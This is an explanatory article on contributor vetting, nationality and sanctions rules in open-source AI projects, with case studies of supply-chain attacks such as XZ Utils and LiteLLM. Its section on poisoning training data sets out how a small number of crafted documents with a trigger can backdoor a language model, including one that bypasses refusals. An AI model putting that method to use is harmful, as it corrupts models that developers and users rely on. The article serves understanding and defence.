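# Contributor vetting and nationality restrictions in open-source AI projects

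## What does vetting a contributor to an open-source AI project mean?

Contributor vetting means checking who people are, or whom they work for, before a software project accepts their work or gives them authority over its code. Open-source projects publish their source code for anyone to read, change and reuse, and most accept improvements from strangers. They customarily judge the change and ask little about its author. This custom has come under pressure in AI because many of the people who write the field's shared software live in China, and some open-source contributors work for firms under Western sanctions.

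What a check could protect against depends on how much power a contributor holds, and that varies a great deal within a single project.

### How a change becomes a release

AI tooling is the shared software that developers use to train, convert, serve and test models. One example is vLLM, which runs a trained language model and returns its answers to users. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports more than 5.6 million installs of vLLM's Python package a month.

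A change to vLLM starts as a pull request, a proposed edit that others can read and discuss before it enters the code. Anyone with an account on GitHub, which hosts the project, can open one. vLLM's contribution guide requires a sign-off line on every commit (a saved set of edits). The line certifies that the contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. Beyond that, the contributor can only answer comments and wait.

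Automated style checks run first, and a reviewer picks up the change. Anyone may comment on it, but only a committer's approval counts. Committers have write access to the code and are maintainers in the usual sense, meaning people who may approve changes or publish releases. Once a committer thinks the change is ready, the heavier tests start, sometimes more than 100 jobs in parallel. Every build machine can read from a shared store of compiled code, but only the machines that build the main branch can write to it, so a stranger's pull request cannot leave anything there for later builds to use.

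vLLM's *Governance Process* requires one committer's approval for a merge, and if a changed file has a designated owner, the owner should review the change too. Five lead maintainers can also merge trivial or urgent fixes directly and override a failed test when the failure is unrelated to the change. Luu reports that the project merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, or 64 a day. At that pace, one committer's review is often the main human safeguard against a bad change.

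Merged code does not reach most users until a release. Every second Monday, a release manager picks the recent commit with the best test results and splits off a copy of the code. People can request further fixes to that copy until Wednesday. Each release candidate must then pass the full test suite and benchmarks for speed and accuracy before the team builds seven Python packages and eleven container images. Whoever controls this last step could, unlike a reviewer, ship something that differs from the code everyone reviewed, because most users install the finished package and never compile the source.

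Contributors gain authority in a project through their work. Any vLLM committer can nominate a new one; the committers discuss and vote in private, and a two-week period for objections follows. Past committers had typically submitted 30 or more substantial pull requests and reviewed about ten from other people. PyTorch (2026), the framework many researchers use to build and train neural networks, requires less of maintainers of its build and test systems: six commits, at least one of them from the last six months, and no objection from the current maintainers. vLLM's written criteria do not mention residence or citizenship. They mention employers only to say that committer status "belongs to individuals, not companies", so a committer who changes jobs keeps the right to merge, regardless of the new employer.

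### Foundations, agreements and what they record

Some projects belong to a company, which controls the intellectual property and employs the maintainers (Osborne, 2024, *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*). Others are hosted by a foundation, a non-profit organisation that lets competing firms share control on neutral ground. Meta transferred PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, the largest such foundation. vLLM joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, in 2025, according to *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (Ant Open Source, 2025), a short history from the open-source office of the Chinese company Ant Group.

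A foundation affects vetting because it is a legal entity bound by its home country's sanctions law. The US-based Linux Foundation says it has built compliance or verification checks into many of its processes and tools. A project's own rules may therefore describe only part of the screening its contributors go through.

Contributor licence agreements have a different purpose, which is to establish that the project and its users may use the code while the author keeps ownership of it. PyTorch adopted one while Facebook ran the project, and offered two versions. Individuals sign once, and the agreement ties their GitHub username to all their future contributions. People who contribute as part of their job may need a corporate agreement, for which the company supplies a list of its employees' usernames. That list is the nearest thing to an employment record that an ordinary open-source project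 holds, and it exists to prevent copyright disputes. Under vLLM's guide, only people who want a faster review need to provide a verifiable company or university email address.

It is also getting harder to say who the contributor is. Software agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). vLLM refuses pull requests that are purely an agent's work and holds the human submitter responsible for every line, so there is still a person to vet, at least formally.

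The volume of machine-written code has led to a distinct kind of gatekeeping. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes the settings that GitHub now offers. Maintainers can accept pull requests only from collaborators they have added to the project, or cap how many an outsider may have open at once (vLLM's cap is six). Since October they can exempt accounts above a certain age or with enough merged work. These settings sort people by track record. Chiang argues that they address the problem of volume but not the problem of trust, which seems right, because an account's age doesn't show who controls it.

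### Where outsiders enter a model project

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download. Like AI tooling, it is free to use, but developers make it very differently. Most train the model in-house and publish the resulting weights, which are billions of numbers, as a finished file. Outsiders do not submit edits to them. For the weights of a model like Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, contributor vetting therefore mostly means choosing whom the company hires.

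Outsiders most often contribute by fine-tuning, which means downloading a model, training it further on a smaller dataset and publishing the result as a separate model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analysed 1,981 American and Chinese models from a public leaderboard. It classed 189 as official releases and the other 1,792 as community fine-tunes or other derivatives. None of these derivatives altered the original model, so its developer has nobody to screen, and the person downloading a derivative has to decide whether to trust whoever made it.

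Outsiders also have a less visible influence through datasets and evaluations. People who add text to a public training set can affect every model trained on it, and people who write tests affect which software and models pass. vLLM, for example, measures accuracy before each release with lm-eval, an open-source testing tool that has its own outside contributors.

A few projects have opened up the training itself. BigScience, a research workshop, brought together more than a thousand researchers, many of them volunteers, to produce BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The company Hugging Face coordinated the workshop in 2021 and 2022. Participants chose the languages and gathered the text, while a small engineering team ran the training on a French public supercomputer. For INTELLECT-2, which the start-up Prime Intellect released in 2025, strangers lent their computers to generate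 the practice answers from which the model learned. Software verified that each machine had run the right model, so the work could be checked without anyone knowing who owned the machine.

Even if everyone who trained a model passed a background check, the model may still run on vLLM, open-source software that includes code from people nobody checked.

### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a project, or a government, decides to restrict some contributors. It can write the restriction in four ways, which people often run together.

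A list-based rule restricts the people and organisations on an official list, their employees, and the organisations they own. The best-known list is the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans generally may not do business. An employer rule restricts people based on who they work for, whether or not the employer is on a list. For example, a project might bar the staff of all military laboratories. A location rule restricts people based on where they live or connect from, and a nationality rule restricts them based on their citizenship or national origin.

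Three hypothetical contributors illustrate how the rules differ: a Russian citizen who works for an ordinary company in Germany, a German who works for a Russian firm under sanctions, and a Chinese student with no employer. In this example, none of them is personally on a list, the employer rule covers the Russian firm, and the location and nationality rules target Russia and China.

| Does the rule restrict this person? | Russian citizen working in Germany | German employed by a sanctioned Russian firm | Chinese student with no employer |
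|---|---|---|---|
| List-based rule | No | Yes | No |
| Employer rule | No | Yes | No |
| Location rule | No | Only if living in Russia | Only if living in China |
| Nationality rule | Yes | No | Yes |

The nationality rule gives the opposite answers to the first two. It excludes the two people with no known tie to any government or sanctioned firm and admits the one whose employer is under sanctions. Citizenship is therefore a poor proxy for state affiliation, meaning a tie to a government through employment, funding, ownership of the employer or direct tasking. A defender of the nationality rule could reply that a government can also pressure citizens who have no tie to it today. That is a fair point, but the risk is greater for people within the government's reach, so it better supports a location rule. It does little to justify treating the Russian in Germany differently from the colleague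 at the next desk.

The student's case is less settled than the table suggests, because universities fund and direct students without always employing them. Whoever writes an employer rule has to decide whether enrolment counts, which matters because some Chinese universities are under US export restrictions.

### Screening by the project and screening by its users

All four rules can be applied at two points. A project can use them to decide who may take part before accepting their code. A company or government agency can use them to decide what to install after the code is released, which doesn't change anyone's standing in the project.

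American politicians have so far shown considerable interest in the second kind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. One group of its recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", is about an organisation's own systems, and following it would not require any project to turn a contributor away.

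Users can sometimes be more selective than a project can. llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, has accepted about 130 changes to the component that supports chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer under US export restrictions (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*). The project keeps such components in separate directories and lets people choose which ones to include. A user who distrusts the Huawei component can build the program without it, and nobody has to leave the project. Users can't leave out the core code, though, because every version shares it. They also have less information than the project does, since they can see the public record of names and email addresses but not the agreements that contributors signed.

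### Where contributors live

How much a project would lose under any of these rules depends on how many people the rule would affect, and the numbers are rough. The most striking are in Ant Open Source's history of the two projects, which puts about 33 percent of vLLM's contributors in China and about 52 percent of the contributors to SGLang, a rival program for serving models. The post is dated 17 December 2025, and its general community statistics are dated 22 August 2025. Ant Open Source does not explain how it worked out the location shares, or whether a "contributor" is someone whose code the project merged or anyone who joined a discussion.

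For Ant Open Source's *Open Source LLM Development Landscape 2.0* (2025), the same office examined roughly 366,000 accounts active in open-source AI projects and could locate only 124,351 of them, about a third. Of those, 24 percent were in the United States and 18 percent in China. By volume of contributions, the American share was 37.4 percent and the Chinese share 18.7 percent. If vLLM's contributors disclose their locations at a similar rate, the 33 percent describes only the minority who chose to state where they live.

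Official American figures look quite different. In the National Science Board's *Global Contributions and Collaborations in Open-Source Software* (2026), the United States accounts for 14.4 percent of contributions to new GitHub repositories in 2024, down from 38 percent in 2010. India (10.1 percent), Brazil (8.8 percent) and Germany (5.6 percent) come next, and China is not in the top four. But the board counts software of every kind and leaves out repositories without a known location. It also gives each new repository equal weight, so a student's homework counts as much as a new inference engine. The 2024 figures exclude vLLM because it launched in 2023. Counting people changes the ranking again. Jiang, in *China tops India, US and EU with growing pool of open-source developers*, reports estimates of 2.2 million active open-source developers in China in 2024, against 1.7 million in the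 United States.

The Ant figures are more relevant to AI tooling, though they are poorly documented. If they are accurate, a location rule against China would remove about a third of vLLM's contributors and half of SGLang's. They can't be used to estimate the effect of a nationality rule, because a Chinese engineer in Toronto counts as Canadian and an American in Shanghai counts as Chinese.

Employer rules require different data, and more recent data are available for llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 changes merged into the project between March 2023 and March 2026. People with no identifiable company wrote roughly 65 percent of the changes in the earliest quarters and about 30 percent by 2026, as corporate contributors and the core team contributed a larger share. An employer rule would therefore affect more of the work now than three years ago. The researchers identified employers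 mainly from membership of the project's GitHub group, email domains and the company field in GitHub profiles, and marked the remaining contributors as unknown.

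## What can a hostile contributor do, and would nationality rules have stopped past attacks?

An AI project that restricts contributors could lose a large part of its workforce. Whether it would become any more secure depends on who the attackers are and how they get into open-source software.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust and install. AI tooling is a good target because it tends to run alongside things worth stealing, such as cloud accounts, keys to paid AI services and customers' data. The harm a hostile contributor can do depends on which part of the project they can change.

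### Ways into an AI project

The obvious attack is to submit a source code change that does something useful but also adds a vulnerability to exploit later. The vulnerability can look like an honest mistake, such as a missing check on the length of an input, so a reviewer who finds it later can't tell whether it was deliberate. But the attacker has to get the change past a reviewer first, and the evidence stays in the project's public history.

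Few people read a project's build and release scripts, which turn source code into an installable package and often have access to the project's passwords and signing keys. An attacker who controls this stage can make a malicious package look official. In October 2026 someone did this to LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets developers reach many companies' models through one interface. LiteLLM (2026) reported that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so checking for LiteLLM's signature would not have exposed it.

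Model files can carry ordinary malware. PyTorch users for years saved models in pickle, a standard Python format that can store instructions the computer runs when it opens the file. Loading a stranger's model could therefore give an attacker control of the computer. Many developers have moved to safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their labels, though some models still come with Python code. Add-ons create a similar risk. *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (Markovic, 2026) describes a tampered extension for Anthropic's coding assistant on Open VSX, a public registry of add-ons for code editors. The extension opened a hidden login to the developer's computer and sent data to the attacker.

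A file that runs no code can still contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave. A backdoor in a model is behaviour that appears only when the input includes a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests miss it because they don't include the trigger, and nobody can find it by reading the model's billions of weights. Outsiders rarely handle a developer's official weights, so the people best placed to plant a backdoor are the developer's own staff, anyone who publishes a fine-tuned derivative, and anyone who breaks into the site that hosts the files. *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database* (Cimpanu, 2026), a bulletin on several incidents, reports a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models.

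### Poisoning the training data

Tampering with training data requires the least access, because developers collect much of it from the public web. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. If so, larger models would be safer, because their training collections are so large that even 0.1 percent is more text than anyone could plausibly plant.

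*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments.

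The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. It failed with 100 documents. The team saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German, and with fine-tuning, where the trigger made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack.

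Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers chose it for the study partly because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Their largest model was small compared with today's leading systems. They also assumed that the attacker's documents would reach the training set, and did not test whether any would get past a real developer's filters. A subtler backdoor, such as one that makes a coding agent insert security flaws, might need many more documents.

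Someone who helps assemble a public dataset could easily add 250 documents. So could anyone who publishes web pages, and contributor vetting would not cover them because they don't have to join a project. Vetting could cover the outside contractors who write fine-tuning examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate this group, but add that the feasibility of doing so is less well studied.

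### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-documented case of a hostile contributor earning a project's trust comes from outside AI, in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin, who designed its file format with some help in the 2000s, maintained the project as an unpaid hobby.

The dated entries in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begin on 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. More patches followed, and they look fine even in retrospect. In April 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for the delays and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger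 role.

Kumar then emailed that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and he reminded the list that this was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand the project over. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the complainants' email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in leaked databases, so the attacker probably invented these people to wear Collin down. Bansal and Scott (2024), in *The 5×5—The XZ backdoor*, also attribute Jia Tan's promotion to pressure from other accounts.

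Jia Tan was merging code directly by December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, and published a release the following March. Some of their next steps look like preparation for the backdoor. They had Google's automated testing service send them its bug reports, disabled in those tests a feature the backdoor would later use, and moved the project's website to a page they controlled.

In February 2024 Jia Tan hid the backdoor in the project's test files. A compression tool needs deliberately damaged files for its tests, and reviewers don't expect to be able to read them. The script that extracted the hidden code appeared only in the packaged release, so anyone who read the public source repository saw only part of the attack.

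The attack targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux modify OpenSSH in a way that makes it load XZ's library, which it doesn't otherwise use. On those systems, an attacker who sent the right hidden command could run anything on the server without logging in. Jia Tan and a few newly created accounts urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version of XZ quickly. They may have been hurrying because a developer who knew nothing of the plot had proposed a change that would have stopped OpenSSH from loading the library.

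Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were using a lot of computing power and taking about 0.8 seconds when they should have taken 0.3. He had also seen odd memory errors. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the fault to XZ itself. He published the discovery in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) on 29 March, five weeks after the first infected release. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

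Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, as Mastronardi (2026) confirms in *Half a Second*, a book about the case. Strider (2025), a company that sells contributor screening, refers to "the nation-state group behind this attack" but concedes that its identity is unknown. Two years of patient work suggest a state or someone with similar resources, but not which state. The name Jia Tan looks Chinese, but the attacker chose it. The time zones on the commits are no better as evidence because git does not verify them, as Down (2024) pointed out in a reply on the oss-security mailing list.

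A nationality rule probably would not have helped. Jia Tan gave a Gmail address, and someone prepared to spend two years on the attack could have picked a German name if XZ had barred Chinese contributors. Requiring proof of identity would have been a bigger obstacle, but Collin was struggling to keep up with his email and could hardly have checked passports. The pressure campaign worked because he had too little help, and a rule that turned away honest volunteers would have made the shortage worse.

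### Trusted insiders and stolen accounts

Freund considered two explanations for the malicious commits: the committer was involved, or someone else had taken over the committer's computer. He thought the second less likely because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. A background check might expose a dishonest insider, but it can't detect an outsider using an honest maintainer's account.

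In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would catch deliberately flawed patches. They sent a handful under invented names from Gmail accounts, and none of the flawed ones ended up in the kernel. In April 2021, after a student there submitted more dubious patches, the senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university. Developers then reviewed the university's earlier contributions and found that most were sound.

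In practice, the ban excluded people based on their employer, including those who had nothing to do with the experiment. It would not have stopped the original patches, because they didn't come from university addresses.

The other case is node-ipc, a JavaScript package that helps programs exchange messages. In March 2022 its American author, protesting against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, published versions that overwrote files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. The author had created the package and was entitled to publish it, so the project had nobody to vet.

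Most of the recent attacks on AI tooling involved no trusted insider. In December 2024, an attacker opened a pull request to Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images, from a branch whose name contained a command. The project's automation read the name and ran the command, which let the attacker plant files in the shared build store. Nobody had approved the pull request, but the next official release contained a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. vLLM's restrictions on its own build store guard against this kind of attack. To stop it, a vetting policy would have had to check everyone who opened a pull request.

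Shai-Hulud, a worm (a self-spreading program) that appeared in September 2025 on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, used stolen access on a larger scale. It searched infected developers' computers for login credentials, then used them to publish infected versions of the packages those developers maintained. Each new victim was a genuine maintainer, and the more trusted they were, the further the worm could spread. LiteLLM describes a May 2026 attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, that published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was the official software for using models from the French developer Mistral AI. By September 2026, Shai-Hulud was searching 469 places for credentials, including the settings files of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What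 That Means* (2026).

LiteLLM was compromised twice in 2026. The first compromise, in March, was part of a campaign that Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces to Trivy, a scanner that projects run to find security problems in their software. The attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March, and malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared five days later on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* links those versions to a compromised maintainer account.

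In August, Australian police charged two men from Perth, aged 21 and 23, accusing them of being principal participants in TeamPCP, the criminal group blamed for the campaign. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that investigators estimate the group compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials. Vicens (2026), in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*, describes both men as Australian. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, a rule against contributors from hostile states would not have excluded either man, even if both had applied under their real names.

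Five months before the October compromise, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but never cancelled the key. The attacker used the key to obtain a token that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access.

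*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), an early report, also reports that the hackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit and to approve the malicious packages. LiteLLM later warned that some of its early statements were incomplete, so this detail may need correcting. If it is right, even a requirement for separate approval failed, because the hackers could approve their own packages.

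*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that once the infected package was installed, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes the same technique in software for building AI agents.

### Would any of the four rules have blocked these attacks?

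The table shows how the four kinds of rule would apply to these incidents, assuming that the location and nationality rules cover Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, that the list-based rule follows US sanctions, and that the employer rule covers the military and intelligence bodies of those four states. Another assumption is that the project takes contributors at their word about who they are, since ordinary projects have little other evidence of identity.

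| Incident | Way in | Who did it | List-based rule | Employer rule | Location rule | Nationality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota patches, 2020–21 | Flawed patches under invented names | University researchers | No | No | No | No |
| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | Promotion to maintainer under a false identity | Unidentified | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| node-ipc, 2022 | The maintainer's own release | Its American author | No | No | No | No |
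| Ultralytics, 2024 | Command hidden in a pull request | Unidentified | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Stolen maintainer credentials | Unidentified when it appeared | No | No | No | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Compromised maintainer account | TeamPCP; two Australians charged | No | No | No | No |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Exposed key that nobody cancelled | Unidentified | No | No | No | No |

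"Unlikely" means the rule would have worked only if the attacker came from one of the four states and admitted it. The answer is "no" for the last three attacks, wherever the thief came from, because the rule would have checked the account's rightful owner. Dan Geer and colleagues similarly found no known compromise that taking location into account would have prevented.

The seven incidents are a small sample, and a biased one because it includes only discovered attacks. Freund found the XZ backdoor partly by luck, so others may remain undiscovered. Careful insiders working for a capable state are the most likely to stay hidden, so the table can't show that they are rare. In five of the seven cases, though, the attacker either used stolen access or was based outside the four states. Nobody has publicly established where the XZ and Ultralytics attackers came from.

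States do attack open-source software. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks through open-source packages. This is the kind of case that most favours a nationality restriction, since few projects would knowingly accept a North Korean government hacker and US sanctions already cover the country. But the group hid malware in packages that developers trusted. Defenders lacked a way to recognise the attacker, and another rule against North Koreans wouldn't have provided one.

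### The argument from compulsion

The best argument for considering nationality is that a government can pressure citizens who have no other tie to it today. This argument doesn't depend on past attacks. A maintainer with a ten-year record of good work would be far more useful to an intelligence agency than a newcomer with a fake identity, and a background check can't predict whether a government will pressure that maintainer later.

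China's laws strengthen this argument. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The duty comes with citizenship, and Article 7 makes no exception for citizens who live abroad. The law's wording therefore supports a nationality rule better than a location rule. But Article 7 doesn't define the help an agency may ask for and sets no penalty for refusing. A government that wanted someone to plant a backdoor would probably rely less on a statute than on threats, which work best on people it can reach.

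China's rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, affect ordinary work more directly. Suppliers of network products must report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. People who find an undisclosed flaw may not share it with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. If a Chinese cloud company builds a service on an open-source AI tool and one of its engineers finds a serious flaw in the tool, the engineer can tell the project, but the company may also have to tell the ministry, perhaps before a fix exists. The state would then have some time to exploit the flaw, and the engineer would have done nothing wrong under Chinese law.

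An early case shows the pressure falling on an employer. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source component that records events in a vast number of programs, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not informed it promptly. That penalty would give any of the company's engineers a reason to be careful, whatever their nationality, but would mean little to a Chinese citizen working for a Canadian firm in Toronto.

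Other governments can compel developers too. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets authorities order software companies, and individual developers of any citizenship, to help them and even to build new capabilities, if the software serves an online service with users in Australia. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the government issue secret notices requiring companies to maintain ways of giving authorities access to data. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users after reportedly receiving such a notice.

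A defender of nationality rules would answer that these powers have limits that China's lack. Australia's law forbids orders that would create a systemic weakness, and its courts are independent of its government. This difference gives an American defence agency good reason to worry more about Chinese pressure than Australian pressure. A project with users all over the world is in a different position, because some of them have as much reason to fear the American or Australian government as the Chinese one.

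Even if a project is concerned only with China, a contributor's citizenship is a weak guide to whether the Chinese government can pressure them. Chinese police can detain an American who lives in Shanghai, and China has prevented foreign citizens from leaving the country. A naturalised Canadian whose parents live in Wuhan may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen in Toronto with no close family in China. A nationality rule would admit the American and the Canadian and exclude the Chinese citizen. A location rule would exclude the American but still admit the Canadian. Family ties may matter most, but a project couldn't establish them without questioning volunteers about their relatives, and the people under the most pressure would have the most reason to lie.

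The harm a government can do by coercing a contributor depends on that contributor's access. If the contributor can only open pull requests, the government gets no more access than anyone with a free GitHub account. But if it coerces a maintainer who can publish a release without anyone else's approval, it can put its own code on every computer that installs the next version.

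## What do sanctions laws forbid an open-source project to do?

A project can decide how much to worry about a government coercing one of its maintainers, but it has less choice about sanctions. Sanctions are laws against dealing with particular people, organisations or places, and they apply to volunteers as well as banks. Governments didn't write them with open-source collaboration in mind, so it is often hard to tell what they forbid. American sanctions matter most to AI tooling because they bind the Linux Foundation, which hosts PyTorch and vLLM.

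### How American sanctions work

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the US sanctions programmes. Its rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies and foundations set up under US law, and anyone in the United States. They mostly don't apply to a French maintainer working in Lyon. But the law also forbids people to "cause a violation", so the maintainer could be liable for drawing an American colleague or foundation into a forbidden deal.

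Civil liability is strict, so someone can be liable without knowing they broke the rules. The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, the legal basis of most sanctions programmes, sets the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have since raised the fixed sum, which is the maximum for a free patch because the transaction has no monetary value. Only people who break the rules wilfully can be imprisoned, for up to 20 years.

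Under the same law, courts may not hold anyone liable for what they do, or decline to do, in good-faith reliance on it. A foundation therefore seems to run less legal risk by wrongly excluding a contributor than by wrongly admitting one, which gives its lawyers a reason to exclude people in doubtful cases.

Americans must avoid dealing with the Specially Designated Nationals, or SDNs, on OFAC's main list and must freeze any SDN property they hold. OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2022) define property to include copyrights, contracts and "services of any nature whatsoever", so a law about frozen assets can affect a volunteer who reviews code.

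OFAC also blocks any entity in which SDNs together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, so checking a contributor's employer against the list is not enough. Suppose a contributor works for an unlisted robotics company in which one SDN owns 30 percent and another owns 25 percent. Their combined stake is 55 percent, so Americans must treat the company as if it were on the list. If the second SDN sold six percentage points, the total would fall to 49 percent and the rule would no longer apply.

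When an SDN holds a stake through another company, OFAC counts either all of the stake or none of it, depending on whether SDNs together own at least half of that company. Suppose the first SDN holds its 30 percent through a holding company. If the SDN owns half of the holding company, OFAC treats the holding company as blocked too and counts all 30 points, although the SDN's economic share is only 15. If the SDN owns 49 percent of the holding company and no other SDN has a stake in it, OFAC counts none of the 30 points.

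A company can pass this test and still be off limits. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* (2026) describes guidance on sham transactions that OFAC issued on 31 March 2026. OFAC now expects people to consider who really controls or benefits from property. Its warning signs include sales to relatives, on unusual terms or close to the listing date. In the robotics example, OFAC would want to know who bought the six points and whether the seller still had a say in the company.

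A match in OFAC's search tool doesn't necessarily mean that all dealings with a company are banned, because the tool also covers lists with narrower effects. For example, according to an answer on Open Source Stack Exchange, the orders that name Huawei stop Americans from investing in it but don't ban all dealings with it, and its engineers have stayed on as Linux kernel maintainers. Being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a separate export-control list, doesn't make a company an SDN either.

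### Sanctions on whole territories

Some sanctions programmes cover a territory or government that the SDN list doesn't name. The Linux Foundation's examples are Iran, the Crimea region of Ukraine and the Government of Venezuela. Searching the list for a student in Tehran would probably find nothing, even though American sanctions restrict services to people in Iran. Sanctions on a government also cover its agencies and people who act for it, so they work more like a restriction based on a contributor's employer.

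Russia is not under an embargo of this kind, but one American ban covers everyone there. OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (2024), in force since September 2024, forbids Americans to supply IT consultancy and design services to "any person located in the Russian Federation". In its FAQs on the ban, OFAC (2024) defines these services to include technical advice and writing the code for an application. Read literally, the ban could apply to an American maintainer who helps a stranger in Moscow design a new feature.

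OFAC's restrictions on IT services to Russia probably don't apply to most AI tooling, because they exclude services for software that the Commerce Department allows, or would allow, people to send there. OFAC's examples of permitted work include helping a Russian individual troubleshoot a free, publicly available teleconferencing program, while its examples of forbidden work include building custom software for a Russian company's internal use. Answering a bug report from Moscow is closer to the permitted example, but adapting vLLM to run inside a Russian company's own systems is closer to the forbidden one, even if the maintainer isn't paid.

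The ban applies regardless of citizenship. OFAC allows the same services for a Russian-owned company in another country if the company doesn't pass them on to anyone in Russia. But the ban covers services to an American citizen living in Moscow, because they are located in Russia.

### The Linux Foundation's guidance

The Linux Foundation published the most detailed advice on these rules for open-source developers, *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source*, in January 2025, three months after the Linux kernel removed several Russian maintainers. According to the guidance, most sanctions programmes don't restrict the import or export of "informational materials", such as books and films, and OFAC appears to treat open-source code as one of them. A project may therefore receive a patch that an SDN's developer has already written, and its maintainers may judge it on its merits, modify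 it and merge it.

The exemption covers only code that already exists. If the maintainers ask the SDN's developer to write something new or revise the patch, they are no longer just receiving information. Helping the developer diagnose a problem or discussing how to improve the fix also goes beyond receiving information, and could count as a service to the SDN. The foundation advises keeping communication "strictly one-way", and gives the same advice about contributors in sanctioned regions.

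It also advises maintainers to consider who benefits from the change. A fix for a general fault should be acceptable, but a driver that makes an SDN's processor work with the project's software would likely be a problem, even if the SDN paid a developer in an unsanctioned country to submit it. The foundation describes a common pattern in which a project blocks an SDN's developer and then receives much the same patch from another account, sometimes an anonymous one. It recommends treating the second submission like the first.

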